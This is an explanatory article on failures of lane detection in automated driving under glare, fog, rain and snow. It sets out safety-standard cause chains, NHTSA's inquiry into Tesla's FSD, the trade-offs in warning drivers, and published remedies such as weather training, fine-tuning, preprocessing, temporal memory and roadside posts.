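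Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain the standard's account of cause and effect. A system may have an insufficiency of specification, for example if its designers chose too short a detection range. Or it may have a performance insufficiency, such as an obstacle detector that misses too many obstacles. Either can stay hidden until a triggering condition, a particular combination of circumstances, activates it and produces an error. For a lane line in glare, the chain could look like this:

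| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A low sun shines into the camera on a road with worn paint |
| Performance insufficiency | The detector scores low-contrast lines below its threshold |
| Output error | The detector reports no right-hand line for two seconds |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car drifts to the right |
| Hazardous event | The drift happens beside a truck |
| Harm | The car hits the truck, unless a driver reacts in time |

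A warning gives the driver a better chance to prevent harm, but it doesn't make the detector better at finding the lane line.

A single missed frame is usually harmless, so it matters how long an error lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore add patterns of errors over time to the standard's model, such as the total time a detector misses an obstacle as the car approaches it. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h has 85 centimetres between its wheels and the lane line and drifts towards the line at an angle of 1 degree. It moves sideways about 48 centimetres a second, so it reaches the line after about 1.75 seconds. During one missed frame, at 30 frames a second, it moves less than 2 centimetres sideways.

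The table applies whether or not the training images contained glare. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, cover both cases by adding a step before the insufficiency. If the training data lacked glare, they would trace the insufficiency to a "domain mismatch" between those data and the conditions of use. Another source is "brittleness", where a small change in the input, including a change of light or weather, causes a large change in the output. This can happen even in familiar conditions. The rest of the chain is the same in both cases. The chain also covers irreducible error, since the insufficiency may lie in a camera that saturates too easily.

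An investigator can therefore describe a failure by this standard from the video, the detector's output and the car's movements, without access to the training data, which suits a case like Tesla's. Engineers still need to know the source of an error when they choose a remedy, as Abrecht and colleagues point out, because the same error can have different sources that need different fixes.

Engineers also have to find out what the triggering conditions are, and a broad label such as "glare" may be too crude. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a method for this and tried it on a lidar system, which measures distances with laser light:

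1. Experts list conditions that they expect to cause misses, such as objects that partly hide one another.
2. A statistical model learns from recorded data how often misses occur under each combination of these conditions.
3. A test picks out new scenes with more improbable results than the model can account for.
4. The experts inspect those scenes for a condition missing from their list, such as dense traffic, and add it to the model.
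5. They repeat the test. If fewer scenes now stand out, the new condition probably matters.

Adee and colleagues class any scenes where the experts find no new condition as "acceptable random occurrences". Some of these may look random only because the recording lacks a detail, such as the position of a drop on the windscreen.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for neural networks

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements the two older standards where a safety-critical part of a car contains AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), developers following the standard should derive safety requirements for the AI, partly from weaknesses found in use, and link each one to specific requirements for the data. They should keep monitoring the system after release, and a modified version needs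 fresh approval before it returns to the road.

Because safety requirements are linked to data, a developer that required its program to recognise glare would also have to state what data on glare the program needs. Such records could answer much of NHTSA's question about how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm illustrate the process with a program that checks whether a car is on a road where its hands-off driving feature is meant to work. The program calculates a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin slowing down within 100 milliseconds. These figures are examples from the paper, not limits set by the standard.

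At the slowest permitted rate, the alert would come at most 0.3 seconds after the program's confidence dropped, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres. In the drifting example, the driver would have more than 1.4 seconds left before the car reached the line. But the 0.3 seconds are counted from the drop in confidence, not from the start of the glare. If the program remains confident in glare, it gives no alert.

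The same example shows how a safety analysis can miss a risk by relying on the driver to supervise. In the paper's analysis under ISO 26262, switching on hands-off driving on an unsuitable road needs no special safety measures, because the driver is responsible for using the feature correctly. Under ISO 21448, it needs a further risk assessment, because people could be hurt and the driver may not always be able to prevent it. Abbaspour and colleagues add that drivers may not know the conditions the feature requires.

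NHTSA infers from the circumstances of the nine crashes that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In its letter, the agency quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including Musk's post that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate. A driver who believes Musk's post has less reason to watch for fog, and so depends more on the warning.

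### Frequent warnings and late ones

A more sensitive program warns earlier and misses fewer real problems, but it also gives more false alerts. Even a highly accurate program can give many. Abbaspour and colleagues require their program to be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false result in ten hours. The second requirement is far stricter, because at five results a second the program gives 180,000 results in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. Errors tend to come in runs, so there would be fewer separate alerts than errors, but probably still too many for a driver to put up with.

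Waiting to see whether a problem lasts removes many false alerts, such as those from sunlight flickering through trees, but it leaves the driver less time to react. If the car in the drifting example waits one second before alerting the driver, the driver has only 0.75 seconds left.

An example with invented figures shows why the more sensitive program may not be the safer one. In a year, a car meets 10 stretches of blinding glare and 1,000 harmless flashes of sunlight:

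| | Sensitive program | Strict program |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in blinding glare | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Alerts in harmless flashes | 100 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 9% | 44% |

The sensitive program misses two fewer warnings than the strict one but gives 90 more false alerts. If drivers respond to every alert, the sensitive program is better as long as one missed warning does more harm than 45 false ones. But drivers who have learned that nine alerts in ten are false may stop reacting. If they responded in time to only 70% of the sensitive program's alerts and to all of the strict program's, the sensitive one would protect them in 7 of the 10 stretches and the strict one in 8. The choice depends heavily on how drivers behave after months of false alerts, which tests of the software alone can't measure.

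A carmaker can also make alerts less intrusive without making them less frequent. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. This would make a false alert less annoying, but a driver looking away from the screen could easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. Tesla's reasons are not public, and nothing in NHTSA's reports shows that the change contributed to any of the nine crashes.

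For each crash, the agency also wants to know how many alerts were visual, how many combined sight and sound, and how many never reached the driver. The last number could help show which part of the alleged defect was involved. If the car recorded an internal alert well before the crash, the program detected the problem and the rule for warning the driver was at fault, but if it recorded none, the program probably failed to detect the impairment.

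Slowing down gives the driver more time without requiring an immediate reaction. At 60 km/h, the drifting car would take 2.9 seconds to reach the line instead of 1.75. But unnecessary braking is also a hazard, especially if another car is following closely. NHTSA has therefore asked what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking related to poor visibility, and whether those changes made FSD miss more real cases.

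## What reduces misdetections in bad weather

The best way to reduce misdetections depends on why the detector missed the line. A detector trained on too few rainy images needs more of them. If the camera recorded no trace of the line, the car needs evidence from another source.

Most tests of these remedies score each frame separately, so a higher score may reflect fewer isolated misses rather than fewer long runs of missed frames. Among the studies below, only those testing detectors that use earlier frames also counted misses in consecutive frames.

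### More examples of a condition

Training on a few real images can substantially improve a detector. LaneATT's F1 on CULane was about 7 points lower after training on LanEvil++'s simulated images than after training on CULane itself. Zhang and colleagues then trained the simulation-trained model on just 100 real images, which closed almost two-thirds of that gap. However, this tested adaptation from simulated images to real ones, not from dry roads to wet ones.

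Labelled images of rare weather are expensive, so Zhao and colleagues generated their own. Besides the gains in real rain and fog described earlier, training on generated images and no real photographs of these conditions raised F1 from 35.4 to 55.7 in real snow, from 22.5 to 60.0 at night and from 20.8 to 69.3 at dusk. The starting scores for night and dusk are suspiciously low. Dusk rarely obscures lane lines more than fog does, so the test photographs probably differed from CULane in other ways too, such as the camera. The gains may therefore not come only from learning to handle different lighting.

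Zhao and colleagues also describe generating several versions of an image and choosing between them partly by F1. This would tend to discard versions where the lines are hard to find, which a detector most needs to learn from.

Images with generated weather also repeat the lane layouts of the originals. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) found that synthetic copies of existing layouts did not improve perception, while inserting new objects into scenes did, even with less than 2% additional data. That result may apply less to lane detection in bad weather, where the synthetic images add new weather rather than new layouts.

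Training on realistic weather seems to help more than training on images altered with simple filters. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) added generated driving videos with rain, fog and darkness to the training data of LATR, a network that locates lanes in three dimensions. Detection improved where pixel filters had helped little. Varying the severity of the weather also helps. Panwar and colleagues found that, in simulated fog, object detectors trained on several fog densities did better than those trained on one.

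### Emphasis on hard examples

If 10% of the training images show rain, counting each of them nine times gives rain and dry weather equal weight. But this adds no new examples, and the network may memorise the few rainy images it has.

Zhang and colleagues developed a more targeted method for LanEvil++, called Attention Area Mixing++. It creates new training images from the patterns that confuse a detector:

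1. Select the images on which the detector's accuracy is below average.
2. Calculate an attention map for each, which shows how strongly the network responds to each part of the image.
3. Cut out sizeable regions with very high or very low attention that do not lie on a lane line.
4. Paste high-attention pieces into low-attention parts of other training images, and low-attention pieces into high-attention parts.
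5. Train the detector on the mixed images.

A pasted shadow edge has no lane label, so the network learns not to detect it as a lane. The method raised accuracy under illusions by an average of 4.23 points across two detectors, LaneATT and the row-wise UFLD. Other methods, such as blanking out random patches or shifting the colours, raised it by an average of 1.24 points.

The illusions had lowered these two detectors' scores by an average of 4.88 points, so the gain is almost as large as the loss. Part of the gain may be a general improvement that would also appear on unaltered images. The original training images contained none of the added illusions, so the method helped in unfamiliar conditions, though only simulated ones. The method is best suited to false lines and distractions, because pasted patches add no evidence of a faint line.

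### Fine-tuning and forgetting

When conditions change after training, developers can fine-tune the detector, which means continuing its training on new images. This changes the same weights that the network uses for the old conditions. Khan and colleagues measured the effect on CLRerNet. They trained it on CULane, then fine-tuned different parts of it on CurveLanes, a collection with many curved roads:

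| Part fine-tuned | Weights changed | F1 on CULane (old) | F1 on CurveLanes (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Constant terms in the output layers | 1,330 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| All output layers | 432,450 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Whole network | 15.8 million | 68.7 | 81.5 |

Fine-tuning more of the network made it learn more from the new data and forget more of the old. The effect was extreme with images of airport taxiways, which usually have a single line in the middle. Fine-tuning the whole network raised F1 on taxiways from 0 to 94.8 but lowered it on CULane to 3.1.

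Such forgetting isn't inevitable. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a CULane-trained LaneATT on their simulated roads, F1 on those roads rose from 55.98 to 68.41, while F1 on CULane fell by only 0.54. Their simulated roads may have resembled CULane more than Khan and colleagues' data resembled the original training data. Khan and colleagues also kept the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights, at its starting value from the original training. A lower rate might have reduced the forgetting.

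One remedy is to keep the original network and give each new dataset its own copy of the later layers. A small classifier selects which copy to use for each image. With a lightweight version of CLRerNet, F1 on CULane stayed at 79.1, while the new copies reached 76.6 on CurveLanes and 86.6 on taxiways. The combined network needed 41% as many weights as three separate ones, and the classifier added only 0.31 milliseconds per image.

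The classifier picked the right dataset for at least 99.6% of images, but sorting images by weather would be harder, because datasets differ in their cameras and roads, whereas drizzle turns into a downpour with no clear boundary. If consecutive frames went to different branches, a detected lane line could flicker even though the rain had hardly changed. Khan and colleagues did not test weather, and they tested each branch on the same dataset it had trained on.

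A simpler precaution is to keep old images in the new training set. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on clear and bad-weather images together, and its score on clear images did not fall.

### Clearer images

A program can sharpen a foggy image or remove rain streaks before the detector receives it, but it can't add information about the line that the camera never recorded. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If x is the camera image, y the true position of the line and z the processed image, calculated from x alone, then

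I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose glare saturates the same part of the image on two roads, only one of which has a line there. If the two images are identical, any program must produce the same output for both, so it can't be right about both roads. This error is irreducible because no processing of the image can remove it.

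Processing an image before detection can make its information easier to use. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) studies this in theory and in experiments, and describes processing that improves a classifier even if the classifier would become optimal with enough training examples. Similarly, a detector trained only on dry roads may miss a faint line but detect it once software has strengthened the contrast.

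Training a model on bad-weather images should make restoring the images first less useful. *Learning degraded image classification with restoration data fidelity* (2021) found that restoring degraded images helped a classifier trained on clean images but harmed one trained on degraded images. Panwar and colleagues also got better results by training object detectors on foggy images than by removing the fog first.

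The same holds for lanes in the test by Zhao and colleagues. They cleaned 200 real images per condition with two programs each, and compared the results with those of a detector trained on generated weather:

| Real images | F1 without a remedy | F1 with the better cleaning program | F1 with weather training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 74.78 | 74.86 | 77.58 |
| Fog | 50.00 | 53.20 | 65.57 |
| Snow | 35.41 | 37.21 | 55.65 |

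The cleaning programs also took between 4.8 and 10.2 milliseconds per image, while training adds no time on the road.

Sang and Norris (2024), in *Improved Generalizability of CNN Based Lane Detection in Challenging Weather*, obtained a larger gain by emphasising edges instead of restoring the image. Their program smooths the image and marks every point where brightness changes by more than a threshold. It then counts the straight lines these points form within a triangle covering the road ahead. It raises the threshold for the next frame if it finds too many lines and lowers it if it finds too few. The program replaces the photograph's red and blue channels with the edge image and keeps the green channel.

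Sang and Norris trained CLRNet ten times with and ten times without this step, always on clear-weather images from TuSimple. They then tested it on five video clips of real rain. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and its spread over the ten trainings:

| Weather | CLRNet | CLRNet with preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 96.63 ± 0.14 | 96.63 ± 0.04 |
| Light rain | 84.34 ± 17.17 | 94.22 ± 2.49 |
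| Heavy rain | 55.28 ± 30.36 | 66.78 ± 17.87 |

Networks that were almost equally good in clear weather differed greatly in rain, which fits Jordan's finding that random seeds matter more in unfamiliar conditions. This spread makes the gain in heavy rain uncertain. If the spreads are standard deviations, the 11.5-point gain has a standard error of about 11, so it could be due to chance. The 9.9-point gain in light rain, with a standard error of 5.5, is somewhat more certain. The accuracy of another detector, RESA, barely changed in heavy rain, from 58.93% to 59.09%.

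None of these networks was trained on rain, so the test doesn't show whether preprocessing would help a detector that was. Sang and Norris designed the threshold to settle within about 30 frames, or one second, but a wiper blade or a tunnel exit changes the image faster than that.

### Better extraction of lane points

Some misses occur after the network has found part of the line. In rain, a segmentation detector often marks lane pixels only in patches, so the simple program that joins the highest-scoring pixels into a line can miss points or pick false ones.

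In *Adaptive Lane Point Extraction in Rain Conditions*, Mahendran, Soong and Wang replaced this program with a small trained network. It divides the output into cells 25 pixels wide and 5 high, and uses both the highest and the average score around each cell. A high average is evidence of a line even where a few pixels are missing, while a single bright pixel in an empty area counts for less.

Mahendran and colleagues tested the method on TuSimple images with generated rain modeled on real rain in Singapore. With the detector ENet-SAD, the false-negative rate fell from 33% to 22% and the false-positive rate from 32% to 21%. The generated dataset includes training images, so the detector had probably been trained on similar rain. They acknowledge that the method can fail when the detector has missed much of a line or given a false one a high score, so it repairs gaps along a line rather than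 long losses of detection.

### Evidence from earlier frames

Earlier frames can provide information that the current image lacks. In SIGMA-Lane, Zhang and colleagues store features from the last eight frames and align them with the current view. They compared several detectors on the video benchmark OpenLane-V. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results, on the assumption that outages begin as often as they end:

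| Detector | Uses earlier frames | Flickering rate | Missing rate | Outages per 1,000 frames of a line | Average outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLRNet | No | 0.054 | 0.224 | 27 | 9 frames |
| LaneTCA | Yes | 0.050 | 0.212 | 25 | 9 frames |
| SIGMA-Lane | Yes | 0.018 | 0.162 | 9 | 19 frames |

SIGMA-Lane had a third as many outages as CLRNet, but its outages were twice as long on average. It missed the line in 17% of frames, while CLRNet missed it in 25%. If SIGMA-Lane's remaining outages are ones that CLRNet also had, memory removed 18 outages per 1,000 frames, averaging only four or five frames each. Memory seems to bridge short gaps and leave most long ones. The two detectors also differ in other ways, and LaneTCA's results show that using earlier frames doesn't guarantee even this improvement. *OMR* (2024), the detector that SIGMA-Lane extends, had the same missing rate of 0.162.

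Memory can also preserve errors, so SIGMA-Lane estimates the probability m that a vehicle covers each part of the image and multiplies the features there by 1 − m before storing them. On VIL-100, this gate and a similar one on the output reduced the missing rate from 0.084 to 0.032. But the gates rely on a program that recognises obstacles such as vehicles, so they would probably not keep a water drop or a patch of glare out of the memory. The training and test videos came from the same collections, and there are no separate results for rain or fog.

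How long a system should keep a past detection depends on what it detected. When its detector misses an object, *Albireo* (2026), a program for detecting objects in video, keeps the object's last known box for at most two consecutive frames. Limits of five or eight frames lowered accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output. Lane markings don't move, so a lane detector can probably keep them longer. But if the car's heading estimate is off by 1 degree at 100 km/h, a stored line drifts about 48 centimetres out of place every second.

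### Maps and other sensors

A detailed map can supply a line's position for as long as the camera can't detect it, if the car's exact position is known and the map is up to date. *Mind the map!* (2023) argues that even imperfect maps help a program estimate lanes from sensor data, including maps that contain only the road edges, are inaccurate or are substantially out of date. *M3TR* (2024) deals with outdated maps, but assumes that the invalid parts have already been identified. Bad weather makes them hard to identify. At roadworks in fog, for example, the camera may not detect the yellow lines that have replaced the white ones on the map.

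Bad weather affects radar and lidar differently than it affects cameras. Panwar and colleagues found that adding radar to a camera and lidar improved object detection at every fog density they simulated. This result doesn't apply directly to lane lines, because flat paint gives radar little to detect.

Raised objects beside the road are easier to find. Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025), in *SnowyLane*, used the white posts that stand half a metre outside the lines on German rural roads. Their program works in three steps:

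1. Detect the posts with a camera or lidar and calculate their positions.
2. Join the posts on each side with a smooth curve.
3. Shift each curve half a metre inwards to obtain the outer lines, and place the centre line using the standard lane width of 3.5 metres.

The distance between opposite posts also gives the number of lanes. If the posts are 8 metres apart, there are (8 − 1) / 3.5 = 2 lanes.

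Gamerdinger and colleagues tested this on simulated roads. The table gives the share of points placed within 10 centimetres of the true line when snow completely covered the road:

| Method | Trained in summer | Trained in winter | Trained in winter, snow falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane lines, camera (SCNN) | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Posts, camera (YOLOv5) | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Posts, lidar (PV-RCNN) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

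Training on winter images reduced the camera's misdetections, because white posts look very different against snow than against grass. Lidar measures shape and distance, so it needed no winter images. But it scored only 0.15 in clear summer scenes, so its accuracy depends on more than the weather.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of posts over SCNN. In light snow, SCNN placed 92% of points correctly in the image but only 6% correctly on the road, so the conversion to road positions may have failed rather than the detection. Under full snow cover, SCNN had a slightly better safety score, at 0.98 against 0.96 for posts detected by camera and 0.91 for posts detected by lidar. The posts stand about 30 metres apart, so the program often detected only one pair ahead. Scores per frame also don't show how long either method would lose the lane.

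### Plausible lines that are wrong

Context and memory have a drawback that a better camera doesn't. They can produce a convincing line where there is none.

After training only on summer images, UFLD still placed 62% of lane points correctly in the image when snow hid every marking, compared with 4% for SCNN. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that all the simulated roads had two lanes of the same width, so UFLD had learned the layout and could predict it without seeing the lines. On a road with a third lane, the same prediction could steer the car wrongly.

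Suppose snow hides the lines on 100 stretches of road, and 10 of those stretches have an unusual layout. A detector that reports only visible lines reports nothing, so the car can alert the driver each time. A detector that assumes the usual layout is right on 90 stretches and scores far higher, but on the other 10 the car follows a wrong line without any warning.

The risk is smaller if the detector marks such lines as inferred. The car could then follow one briefly while it alerts the driver. Lidar measurements of posts might also reveal a wrong guess about the layout, but a second network trained on the same two-lane roads would probably make the same mistake.
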